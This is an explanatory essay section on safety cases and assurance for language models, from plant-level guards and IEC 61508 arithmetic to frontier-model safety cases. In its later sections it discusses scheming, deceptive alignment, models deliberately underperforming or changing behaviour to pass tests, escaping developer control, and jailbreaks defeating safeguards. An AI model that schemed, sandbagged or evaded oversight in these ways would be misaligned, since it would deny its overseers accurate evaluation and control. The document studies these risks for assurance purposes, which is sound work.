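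Developers could restrict a model by removing the abilities its stated use doesn't need. Waymo has partly done this. The student models in its cars learned to produce driving paths and can't answer a passenger's unrelated questions. A plant could likewise use a large model to train a small one that only sorts log entries. The result would be closer to existing narrow networks, which are also hard to assess, though the difficulties are more familiar to assessors. But breadth was the reason for choosing a general-purpose model. It lets the driving system make sense of a burning car, and would let the shift-log model recognize "she's singing again" as a remark about a bearing. If the log entries were predictable enough not to need that breadth, the plant could use ordinary software with a keyword list and a specification.

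So the plant is likely to keep at least some of the model's generality, and its safety case then needs evidence from both the plant and the developer. The plant can supply the tests on its own log. Evidence about deception, or about how easily text can hijack the model, has to come mostly from the developer, who has the access and staff to look for it. Habli and colleagues propose that developers first establish with high confidence that a model doesn't show such behaviour, and that the safety risk be assessed once a use has been chosen. A plant with a standard contract is in a weak position to ask the developer for that initial assurance.

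## Relying on safeguards outside the model

A plant that cannot get assurance about a model from its developer can try to build a system whose safety doesn't depend on the model. In the light-curtain example, a separate interlock stopped the machine regardless of the speed the chat model specified, and an assessor could judge the interlock without knowing anything about language models. Much of industry already works this way, with ordinary equipment running the process and a few simple devices ready to stop it.

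### How much credit the model gets

In a report last revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby sort approaches to AI by how much credit the safety case takes for the AI component. Taking credit for a component means counting on it to work when arguing that the system is safe. In the pure form of what they call the dependability perspective, the AI gets no credit, and other components have to keep the system safe however the AI behaves. The trustworthiness perspective gives the AI full credit based on its training, testing and built-in guardrails. Many positions between the two are possible.

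The no-credit approach predates modern AI. Engineers developed very similar methods for off-the-shelf commercial software and for "software of uncertain pedigree", meaning programs wanted for a critical system that nobody can show were properly developed. They assume such a program may fail and make sure something else prevents the harm. A rented language model fits the "uncertain pedigree" description well, since the plant can't examine its training and couldn't predict its behaviour from the weights even if it had them.

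Because Bloomfield and Rushby see no way at present to understand a trained model thoroughly, they rely on catching its errors. A checker can do this only if somebody has defined what counts as an error, so the plant's operator still has to specify what the model will be used for and the hazards of that use. The only step the operator can skip is analyzing the model itself.

### Checkers, backups and layers

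Bloomfield and Rushby divide an AI system into perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings, and action, which decides what to do. They then add guards, which check the system's behaviour while it runs and can override it. For example, if a drone must stay inside a block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when it reaches the edge, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back without anyone needing to know why the AI headed there.

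They compare eight arrangements, of which these show the main differences:

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure the whole system? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI perception and AI action alone | No | Nothing catches an error |
| A guard that checks actions against the AI's own picture | No | If a pedestrian is missing from the picture, the guard misses them too |
| A conventional backup with its own sensors | Yes | It may intervene abruptly and too often |
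| The same backup, plus a second AI layer that acts earlier | Yes, because of the backup | The layers can disagree and cause false alarms |
| Several backups, with a detector that picks one to suit the conditions | Yes, if engineers can assure the detector | The detector must recognise the conditions correctly |

The extra AI layer adds little to the safety claim but makes the system less disruptive to use. Nuclear power stations have similar layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts towards unsafe conditions, and the safety claim depends on a shutdown system. The limitation system is worth having because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

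Diversity alone doesn't support a strong safety claim, because different AI systems can fail together, just as BMW's three sensors might all fail in thick fog. Bloomfield and Rushby add that it isn't feasible to confirm that the systems fail independently to the degree such a claim needs, and that some situations are hard for every system. They cite a San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a robotaxi, and doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

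A guard can also create hazards. Automatic brakes meant to prevent collisions may cause one by stopping a car hard for a cardboard box. Designers therefore have to plan the main system around the guard, which may mean avoiding safe manoeuvres that would set off the brakes.

### Guards for general-purpose models

When a language model is a component in a system with a specific job, Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can use much the same arrangements. They are more pessimistic about the model as a product in its own right. Its hazards depend on what people use it for, so its protections have to cover many uses, and a general rule is hard to apply without knowing the situation. For example, a guard may be unable to distinguish a request to rewrite a text in better English from an attempt to hide plagiarism.

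Guardrails inside the model also rely on the same picture of the world as the answers they are meant to check, so if the model misinterprets a question, its guardrails probably will too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that internal guardrails can help, but say nobody can assure the benefit. They recommend external checks instead, and want developers to provide interfaces for customers to attach their own. They expect even external checks to give only weak assurance without a conventional backup, and loosely equate weak assurance with one failure in a thousand.

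Bloomfield and Rushby fear that companies will be tempted to remove external checks as models improve, and they use an example from Koopman, a specialist in self-driving cars, to show why that would be a mistake. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first developer has probably seen all 100 faults and can fix them, while the second has seen only about 1% of theirs. Developers therefore can't infer much about the remaining faults from a long record of fixing failures unless they know which kind of system they have. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that language models understand the world well, a view that is less convincing now than when they wrote, but the example doesn't depend on it.

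### The rule on uncertified control systems

IEC 61508 has a rule about control systems that suits the no-credit approach. A control system takes signals from the equipment or an operator and makes the equipment run as intended. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) gives road-vehicle control as an example and counts the driver as part of the system. So a control system under the standard can include a person, whom nobody certifies to a SIL.

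Clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1 states when a control system need not count as safety-related, and so need not meet the standard's requirements for safety functions. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* reprints IEC's summary of the four conditions:

- The safety analysis allows for a dangerous failure rate higher than 10^-5 per hour.
- The plant adequately demonstrates that the control system achieves the rate allowed for.
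- Engineers determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- The control system is separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system.

According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a control system is safety-related if somebody claims a dangerous failure rate below 10^-5 per hour for it to show that the risk is tolerable. That rate is about one dangerous failure every 11 years. The threshold is set there because SIL 1 begins at that rate for functions that work continuously. A plant that believes its model would make a dangerous mistake only once a century can't use that figure in its risk analysis unless it treats the model as a safety-related system.

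The standard does not forbid an uncertified model from running dangerous equipment, which seriously weakens the claim that IEC 61508 rules out every deployment. The plant still needs evidence about the model's error rate and a list of the ways it can fail dangerously. Nobody could realistically write that list for a model that can output any text, but it is short for a model that can only output a temperature: the value can be too high, too low, changing too fast, stuck, or missing.

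Independence also needs more thought when the controller is an AI agent. An old-fashioned temperature controller could not alter the safety equipment, but an agent with access to the plant's network might be able to change the temperature at which a shutdown device acts. The plant has to remove the agent's access to that device, preferably by having no connection between them.

### A heater with a model in charge

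Suppose a model chooses the temperature of an industrial heater every ten minutes, and once a year it chooses one that would cause an accident if nothing intervened. Two safeguards stand in the way. A trip, which is a separate device with its own sensor, cuts the power when the heater gets too hot, and fails to do so on 0.005 of demands. If the trip fails, a mechanical relief valve releases the pressure, and fails on 0.01 of demands. The plant's target is at most 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. If the safeguards fail independently, the expected frequency is:

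1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 accidents a year

This is half the target. The model produces one dangerous setting a year, about 11 times the rate below which a plant would have to treat it as safety-related, so the model can stay uncertified if the plant meets the other conditions.

The calculation still relies on the model a little, because it assumes that the model errs only once a year. At two dangerous settings a year, the result would reach the target. By the arithmetic used for the shift log, the plant would need about 18 months of operation without a dangerous setting to be 95% confident that the rate is below two a year. The plant could collect this modest amount of evidence while a conventional controller runs the heater and the model's choices are only recorded.

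The multiplication fails if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose the plant saves money by having the model and the trip share one temperature sensor. If the sensor reads low, the model adds heat and the trip doesn't act. Even if this happens only once in 200 years, it adds 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 accidents a year and uses up the rest of the target. *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control* (Brazier, 2025) describes a real case. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a faulty level switch kept an alarm silent and also prevented the automatic shutdown. A tank overflowed with petrol, and the vapour exploded.

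### When the model errs 100 times a year

If the same model made 100 dangerous settings a year, it would still get about 99.8% of its 52,560 settings right, which might look excellent in a benchmark. The same multiplication is no longer the right calculation here, but it would give 0.005 accidents a year, 50 times the target.

The trip's figure of 0.005 assumed that demands were rare. For example, a trip would have this figure if it developed a hidden fault once in 100 years and engineers tested it once a year. Each fault would stay hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the trip is broken at any given moment would be 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the model produces one dangerous setting a year, the yearly test has a fair chance of finding the fault before the trip is needed. At 100 a year, the next dangerous setting arrives within about four days of the fault, so almost every hidden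 fault leads to a missed demand.

HSE treats a safety function as low-demand only if it has to act no more than once a year. If it has to act more often, engineers have to use its rate of dangerous failure instead of its probability of failure on demand. In low-demand mode, the trip's probability of failure on demand of 0.005 put it in the SIL 2 range. Its rate of dangerous failure is 0.01 a year, or about 1.1 × 10^-6 per hour, which puts the same, unmodified trip in the SIL 1 range.

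If the crew notice the relief valve opening and keep the heater off until they have repaired the trip, each trip fault makes only one demand on the valve:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is exactly the target. If nobody notices, the model keeps making dangerous settings, about 50 on average before the next yearly test, and each gives the valve another chance to fail. If those chances are independent, the frequency rises to about 0.0037 a year, 37 times the target. Frequent use can also wear out the trip. A contact that sticks once in 10,000 operations hardly matters at one operation a year, but at 100 a year it doubles the trip's failure rate, so even the careful crew misses the target.

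So the model's reliability matters again, even though the plant barely relied on it for safety. In the extreme case, a model that constantly sets the heat too high would leave the trip to control the temperature, and the model would be a disturbance the trip has to correct. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) uses the term "continuous mode" for a safety function that, like this trip, keeps a machine safe as part of normal operation.

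The plant could buy a better trip, although IEC doesn't allow a claim below 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour for any single system in high-demand mode. It would be cheaper to put an ordinary program between the model and the heater that rejects any temperature above a fixed limit. If the program stops 99 of the 100 dangerous settings, the trip again faces one demand a year. The program does the same job as the nuclear station's limitation system. Neither the model nor the program has to be safety-related, because the plant claims only one dangerous setting a year for the two together. The program can't stop a setting that is normally safe but wrong for what is in the heater today, unless it also receives data on the heater's contents.

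### Checking work before anyone uses it

Checking a model's output is easier when it doesn't have to happen within seconds. If a model helps engineers design a safety system (usage level B in TR 5469), people can examine its drafts for as long as they like and discard them if necessary.

Several researchers have tried this with hazard analysis. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) had ChatGPT draft risk analyses for four kinds of machinery: motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses. In the method used, how reliable a safety function must be depends on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. An expert reviewed each draft and sent corrections back, after which all four analyses fully matched existing ones for the same machines. ChatGPT also suggested some extra scenarios,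 and the average rating for time saved was 4.95 out of 5.

The complete agreement is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's ability than it sounds, because it came after an expert had corrected the drafts. With enough rounds of correction, someone who knew nothing about machinery could reach the same agreement. The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from people who knew the answers, and the study's design doesn't fully rule out a similar effect. The time saved was also rated, not measured in hours. The study does support a narrower conclusion, that a competent expert can get a usable analysis out of ChatGPT and will probably feel that it was quick.

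Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety*, compared models with engineers more directly. In structured case studies, models wrote hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements from descriptions of real systems, and Seldon judged the results against experienced engineers' work for relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. Seldon concluded that models are promising as an aid but don't replace the engineers. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, did a hazard analysis of using language models in safety engineering. They traced risks to the tool and to the way engineers interact with it, and proposed validation and training, but nobody has yet shown how well these work in practice.

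The hard part of such a review is checking that the list is complete. An expert who reads a list of 30 hazards can strike out the implausible ones, but the list doesn't show which hazards are missing, and fluent writing may discourage the expert from looking for them. It seems safer for the engineers to write their own list first and then ask the model what they forgot. If the model misses something, they are no worse off than they would have been without it.

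Proofs are much easier to check. In a machine-checkable proof, every step follows a fixed rule, so a conventional program can confirm each one. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude can write proofs of this kind about software, which used to take people a very long time. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. However a model finds a proof, the checker accepts it only if it is valid. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that how an AI arrived at a design doesn't matter if the design passes an adequate independent check.

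A proof checker is close to an ideal guard. It is ordinary software, it doesn't need to perceive the world, and if it rejects a proof, the engineers don't use it. But it checks only the property that somebody wrote down. A proof might show that a heater's control program can never crash with a memory error, but the program could still choose a temperature that bursts the pipe. People have to read the statement that was proved, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and decide whether it is what they need. If a model also translated the requirement from English into formal language, they have to check the translation too.

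### Where outside safeguards run out

The heater was an easy case because switching it off makes it safe, whereas an aircraft in flight or a ventilator in use has to keep running. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which depends on electricity and other supplies. Where safety requires continued action, the guard needs a backup that can take over. A conventional autopilot can do this for some aircraft, but if engineers chose the AI because nothing else could do the task, they have no such backup.

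Other safeguards need AI of their own to detect the danger. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a conventional monitor on an AI pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor enforced a simple rule that the detector must recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 scenes made difficult by rain, fog, glare or obstacles, the detector broke the rule in 31 without giving any warning. The monitor caught 29 of these and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes.

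In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor didn't react because its rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a further rule against labelling a pedestrian as a statue, but applying it requires the true identity of each object, which is available in a simulator but not on the road. With only 31 failures in the sample, the true share that the monitor misses could be nearly one in five. The monitor is a useful addition to a car, but it isn't an assured backup.

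People can check many things that conventional software can't, but they do so unreliably. Engineers usually assume that an operator misses one alarm in ten, and HSE accepts a figure as low as one in a hundred only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Those figures are for alarms with a clear response, which should be "simple, obvious and invariant" according to the guidance HSE cites for safety-related alarms. Finding the one wrong sentence in a page of confident prose is much harder than responding to such an alarm.

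Human reviewers can become less careful as a model improves, because they get used to clean drafts. Suppose a model makes 100 serious errors a year and a reviewer misses one in ten, so ten get through. A newer model makes only ten errors, but the reviewer now misses half of them. Five get through, so a tenfold reduction in the model's errors has only halved the harm. An organisation can measure this effect by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, an organisation that has a human review every output doesn't know how much protection the review provides.

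Advice to the public is the hardest case for external safeguards. When the person with chest pain asks a chat model for advice, there is no equipment to switch off, and a checker would need to know the very answer the person was asking for. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a lay person is unlikely to be able to verify an AI doctor's explanation. A hospital can place a fixed dose limit between a model's prescription and the patient because the prescription passes through the hospital's own system, but a chat user may act on an answer within a minute, with nobody in between. A developer can have a second model screen the answers, which probably prevents some harm, but the second model needs assurance as much as the first.

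## Safety cases for models released for open-ended use

A chemical plant can protect its heater from a model's bad settings, but it cannot control who else uses the model. Some people who demand assurance therefore want the developer to justify releasing the model to the public at all, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

The harms they fear come from the model's availability. Someone might use it to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or the model might escape its developer's control. The heater's trip can't stop a stranger abroad from asking the same model for help with a nerve agent. The stranger won't install a safeguard against their own plan, and the victims may never have used the model, so they have no system in which to install one. That leaves the developer, who can limit who uses the model and what it will do for them, at least until it publishes the weights.

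In 2024, researchers proposed that developers write safety cases for such releases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the arguments a developer could use to show that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then described what a whole case might contain and who would review it. "Frontier AI" here means the most capable general-purpose models. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse developers of redefining "safety case", but Buhl and colleagues at least start from the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties a case to a given operating context.

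### Outcomes instead of fixed rules

Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must show that the system is safe enough, not just that its design follows a standard or that the developer used the best available tests. They trace this idea to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where assurance used to mean following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that these rules didn't encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

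Fixed rules are usually public and short, regulators can enforce them consistently, and a company can tell whether it has complied. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a weak one may get past a reviewer who has to rely on judgement. But regulators can write good rules only if somebody knows which actions reliably make a product safe, and nobody knows that for frontier models. The developers of these models also know more than the regulators, and there are few of them, with enough money to afford safety cases. Buhl and colleagues therefore favour safety cases for frontier models, while keeping fixed rules for risks that people understand better.

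They address the missing operating conditions in a footnote. A safety case for frontier AI need not be about a specific use, they write, because the operating context can be widespread deployment to many users who do whatever they like with the model. The case mainly has to state who can access the model and how. This gives an assessor a written context, but one that excludes very little. The context for the plant's shift-log model was short English notes from three production units, whereas here it is anything that anyone with an account might type. The safety case therefore has to rely almost entirely on its argument rather than on limits to how the model is used.

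### What the sketch contains

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sketch of a case for an imaginary model.

| Component | Content of the sketch |
|---|---|
| Scope | A model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. An AI assistant flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to staff. |
| Period of validity | Until improvements exceed a buffer, which allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software and for some further training |
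| Objective | The risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 10^-7 a year or more |
| Argument | The model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, because it crosses none of a list of capability "red lines" |
| Evidence | A report on how the developer identified risks, expert advice on where to draw the red lines, capability tests, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of improvements after release |

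They don't claim that such a case would be sound, even for models of the near future.

The sketch uses an inability argument, one of the four kinds that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. Under a control argument, the model could cause a catastrophe, but measures around it would prevent one. Under a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. Deference means relying on another AI system's judgement that the model is safe.

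A safety case based on inability suits open-ended release because it doesn't depend on what users want. If a model can't help a novice grow a dangerous virus, it doesn't matter how many novices ask, how cleverly they word the request, or whether they get past the safeguards. The developer can test whether the model is able to give such help instead of estimating how often it would, which looks much easier.

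### Whether a list of forbidden outcomes can replace a specification

"No event that kills 1,000 people" is too imprecise to serve as a specification. An expert might be unable to tell whether a model's paragraph about fermenting bacteria breaches the requirement, because that depends on who receives the paragraph and what they do next.

A prohibition can still be checkable. The light-curtain requirement was a prohibition, and an assessor could check it because the forbidden combination (a command to run and a broken beam) was visible at the moment of decision. The red lines are an attempt to give assessors something equally checkable for models. An assessor can't observe a future massacre, but can observe whether people with basic training get further with a laboratory task when the model helps them. The safety case then needs a separate argument that a model below every red line won't cause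 the forbidden outcome.

A complete hazard analysis is harder to achieve. The analysis for the light-curtain machine covered only that machine, but Buhl and colleagues concede that it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a model released for open-ended use. They also list malfunctions and broad effects on society among the risks for which inability arguments don't yet work well. A model could be far too weak to design a weapon and still produce advice that someone with chest pain should wait until Monday to see a doctor. If a thousand people died separately after following such advice, their deaths might not count against the objective in the sketch, which refers to a single event.

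A list of forbidden outcomes can therefore serve as a partial specification. It could support a claim that releasing a model won't lead to the catastrophes on the list, which are the main worry of people who want developers to justify a release, but not a claim that the model is safe to rely on.

### One chance in ten million

No developer could test the number in the sketch directly. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 10^-7 a year would take about 30 million years without an event, by the same arithmetic used for the shift log. Running many copies of the model at once wouldn't shorten the wait, because they would all be released into the same world.

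The number is also very strict by the standards of functional safety. It corresponds to about 1.1 × 10^-11 an hour, almost 90 times lower than the lowest rate that IEC lets anyone claim for a single system in high-demand mode. Engineers do sometimes reach such figures for accidents by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, as the plant did for its heater. Suppose a developer tried the same with invented figures. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that some group seriously tries to use the model for a mass killing, a one-in-100 chance that the group gets past the safeguards, and a one-in-1,000 chance that the model's help then leads to at least 1,000 deaths:

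0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001 a year

This estimate is 10^-6, ten times the limit, and it overstates how well the safeguards work. Unlike a heater with a safety trip, a determined group will look for weaknesses and keep trying. If each attempt to get past the safeguards has a one-in-100 chance and the attempts are independent, a group that makes 100 of them has about a 63% chance of getting through, which raises the total to about 630 times the limit. Multiplying the figures isn't really justified either, because the groups patient enough to keep trying are probably also the most likely to succeed at the rest of the plan.

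McDermid and colleagues noticed the same gap in early 2025. Developers were reporting that jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, succeeded tens of percent of the time, whereas a safety engineer's target might be one failure in a million operations or fewer. They argued that how far this is from acceptable depends on the context of use. For example, a jailbreak that produces a rude poem hurts nobody.

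An inability argument avoids the attacker's persistence, but the developer still has to be extremely sure of it. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that its model lacks a dangerous capability, and that if it is wrong the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year. The doubt alone adds:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year

That is 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure. Buhl and colleagues describe capability tests as early-stage, with significant disagreement about their validity, so nobody could honestly claim 99.99% confidence based on them.

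They seem aware of this, since they expect early cases to use a qualitative objective or a stand-in such as a capability threshold, and later ones to move towards direct estimates of risk as methods improve. An objective can also be comparative, such as the common one for self-driving cars of being at least as safe as a human driver. For a chat model, the obvious comparison is with the models already on the market. That standard is much easier to meet, and it could let a whole industry justify a high level of risk one release at a time.

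### A real inability case

Google DeepMind has published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It covers use inside the company rather than public release, but it is still a good test of the method because outsiders have reviewed it in detail.

The argument is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If both claims are right, the developer doesn't need to know the model's goals.

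*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) praises DeepMind for publishing the case and finds it unusually explicit. But the case doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether the "model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It seems that even a company that tries to state the context can leave out what an assessor needs.

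The reviewers dispute the first step with counter-examples. DeepMind argues that a model would need exceptional stealth because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case involved stealth. Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' own threshold, but one example is enough to show that ordinary oversight can fail badly.

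On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judge that the tests give moderate support to the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use, which is what matters. The case doesn't rule out the possibility that a model underperforms on purpose. Developers also want some of these abilities because they make products more useful, so the company is working to add abilities that its safety case relies on the model not having.

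The reviewers conclude that tests of a model's behaviour aren't enough on their own to support a decision with such high stakes, and they want evidence about the company's processes as well. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had already made this argument with Rushby. The review took six people about a day a week for three months, and afterwards they still couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or meant it as research.

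### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues offer a way to relate these arguments to ordinary safety engineering. "Downstream" safety is their term for the assessment of a system in its context of use, such as the plant's work on its shift log. "Upstream" safety is the assessment of a general-purpose model's capabilities and built-in controls before anyone has chosen an application, and it includes inability cases.

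McDermid and colleagues think developers could pass on what upstream testing reveals about how a model tends to go wrong. Engineers who analyse a chemical process often work through a list of guidewords for each flow, such as "omission", "too much" or "other than", and ask what would follow. A developer could supply similar prompts for its model, which they call "deviation classes". One might be that the model becomes unreliable when its inputs differ from its training data. A company that had trained a self-driving car in France would then ask what that could mean in Germany. It might check whether some road signs are different, and whether matching signs are the same size, so that the car recognises them from the same distance. A plant using a model could ask the same about a new crew's abbreviations. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and nobody could do this analysis by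 hand at the pace of model releases, so they want software to do much of it.

Other findings aren't specific to one application. Aircraft engineers use the term "particular risk" for a failure with far-reaching effects, such as an engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. McDermid and colleagues put the theft of a model's weights in this group, along with the dangerous capabilities on developers' lists. They suggest dividing the work between regulators. A maritime agency would assess a model that plans ships' voyages, and a national AI regulator would deal with direct uses such as election interference and with risks that cross sectors. For example, if the booking systems for trains, planes and ferries all failed in the same way at once, no single transport regulator would be responsible for the whole problem.

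Drawing on downstream experience, McDermid and colleagues are very doubtful about upstream safety arguments that defer to an AI adviser, because an adviser trained on much the same data as the model it judges may have the same blind spots. They also question how strongly anyone can argue that a model is unable to cause harm when nobody fully understands it.

This would give a plant better information about a model it has already decided to use, but it helps less with the model's release. In the downstream view the paper describes, people can assess a capability's benefit or risk only in an application. Taken strictly, that would make open-ended release impossible to assess. The paper does not draw that conclusion and treats upstream safety as partly a field of its own, but it gives little detail on what evidence should satisfy the national regulator.

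### Objections from safety engineers

The fullest criticism of these safety cases also comes from the University of York, and Habli is an author of both papers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that Buhl, Clymer and their colleagues justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI researchers use the name without the methods, that record no longer supports their safety cases.

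Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for frontier models start too late. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. For frontier models, researchers have mostly written about arguments that a developer makes once the model exists, based on tests that found no problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, rather than because test flights ended without a crash.

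They also find the hazards poorly defined. Clymer and colleagues restrict their analysis to catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But if a developer had given a model a subtly wrong goal, a safety engineer would record that as a hazard from the start and then estimate how bad it could get. Another complaint is that the notation in one template links the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly to evidence, and omits the argument for why that evidence is enough. The DeepMind case was weakest at this same step, between the test results and the ability in actual use.

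Feakins and colleagues sketch a better-built case. Its top claim is that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. It examines two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals during training but doesn't. For each event, the case lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

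For weapons, the reasoning is roughly that the capability comes from information in the training data, which the developer can't remove completely because there is so much of it. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse. Because that works imperfectly, the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as the model flattering users more. On scheming, the paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that reduced the measured rate from over 10% to under 1%.

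This is a clearer record of who decided what and why. But it contains no target, so a reader can't tell whether "under 1%" is good enough, and 1% is far above 10^-7. The evidence comes from published research on various models and methods rather than from one system, so the example shows where evidence would go but doesn't show that anyone has it.

The paper suggests that SILs might help fill this gap. It compares them with the levels in developers' policies, such as Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, and favors backing those levels with industry standards. The two are only partly alike, because a capability level mainly defines when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection and sets no target for reliability. A developer whose model reaches such a level could add the required safeguards and still have no figure for how often they may fail.

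The paper also has difficulty with extinction. If risk is probability times severity and the severity is in effect infinite, even a tiny probability makes the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues apply the British principle that companies must reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. It is hard to see how this helps, since no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Buhl and colleagues offer a more usable version, in which the principle applies only to risks below a fixed limit that nobody may exceed.

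Some of the criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues than to others. They call a safety case a living document that developers start during design and update after release, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's paper briefly discusses this. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on deployment and said that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training. The split between the two camps is also less clear than their labels suggest. Clymer and colleagues proposed that a critic should write a "risk case" against each safety case. McDermid, Jia and Habli thought this might have considerable merit, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

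### When no adequate case exists

Buhl and colleagues don't expect inability arguments to last. If models keep improving, they will cross the red lines, and developers will have to argue that a model that can do something dangerous won't do it. This has already happened for some models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that block dangerous requests, among other protections, because a model might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. An argument for releasing such a model has to rely on these protections.

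Buhl and colleagues write that the other kinds of argument lack well-established methods, and that a capable model might change its behaviour to pass the tests. They conclude that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can be reasonably confident that the risk is acceptable, which means until an adequate safety case is possible. They also consider whether a developer might have good reason for confidence but be unable to write it down, and find this hard to imagine in practice.

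Even without SILs, a demand for evidence that nobody can yet produce again leads to a refusal to release. Buhl and colleagues accept this, but their refusal would not cover every general-purpose model, since a weaker one might still pass on an inability argument. If the case for general release fails, the developer could instead write one for a specific application, but would then give up the open-ended use that the approach was meant to justify.

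Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies would make a high-assurance safety case, one that shows the existential risk from a company over its whole lifetime to be very low, perhaps below 0.25%. Existential risk here means roughly the risk of human extinction or of losing control of the future for good. If AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives within four years, Greenblatt gives the company that builds it less than a 20% chance of making such a case. The company would need to protect the model's weights from the most capable governments and rule out scheming. Even if all the evidence on scheming looked favourable, Greenblatt might still put its probability at about 3%, so other measures would have to cut the risk by a factor of 12 to reach 0.25%.

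Greenblatt also thinks a company that failed to make a safety case would go ahead anyway, because pausing for several years would end its position as a leading developer. Greenblatt thinks a relatively responsible company often should go ahead, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from less careful competitors. Even with looser thresholds, Greenblatt expects safety cases to have only a small effect on companies' behaviour, especially that of the less responsible ones, as quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post that collects views on both sides.

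The same post includes Greenblatt's worry that writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because it has them argue that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies to safety cases done badly. This only partly answers the objection, because a developer with a launch date still writes the case, and good notation won't make it want to find a reason to delay. Independent review deals with the problem more directly, as the DeepMind review did, if the reviewers get access and their findings can affect the decision. Others make the more modest argument that safety cases help researchers, engineers and policymakers work together, which would be useful even if no case ever stopped a release.

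### What developers' policies require

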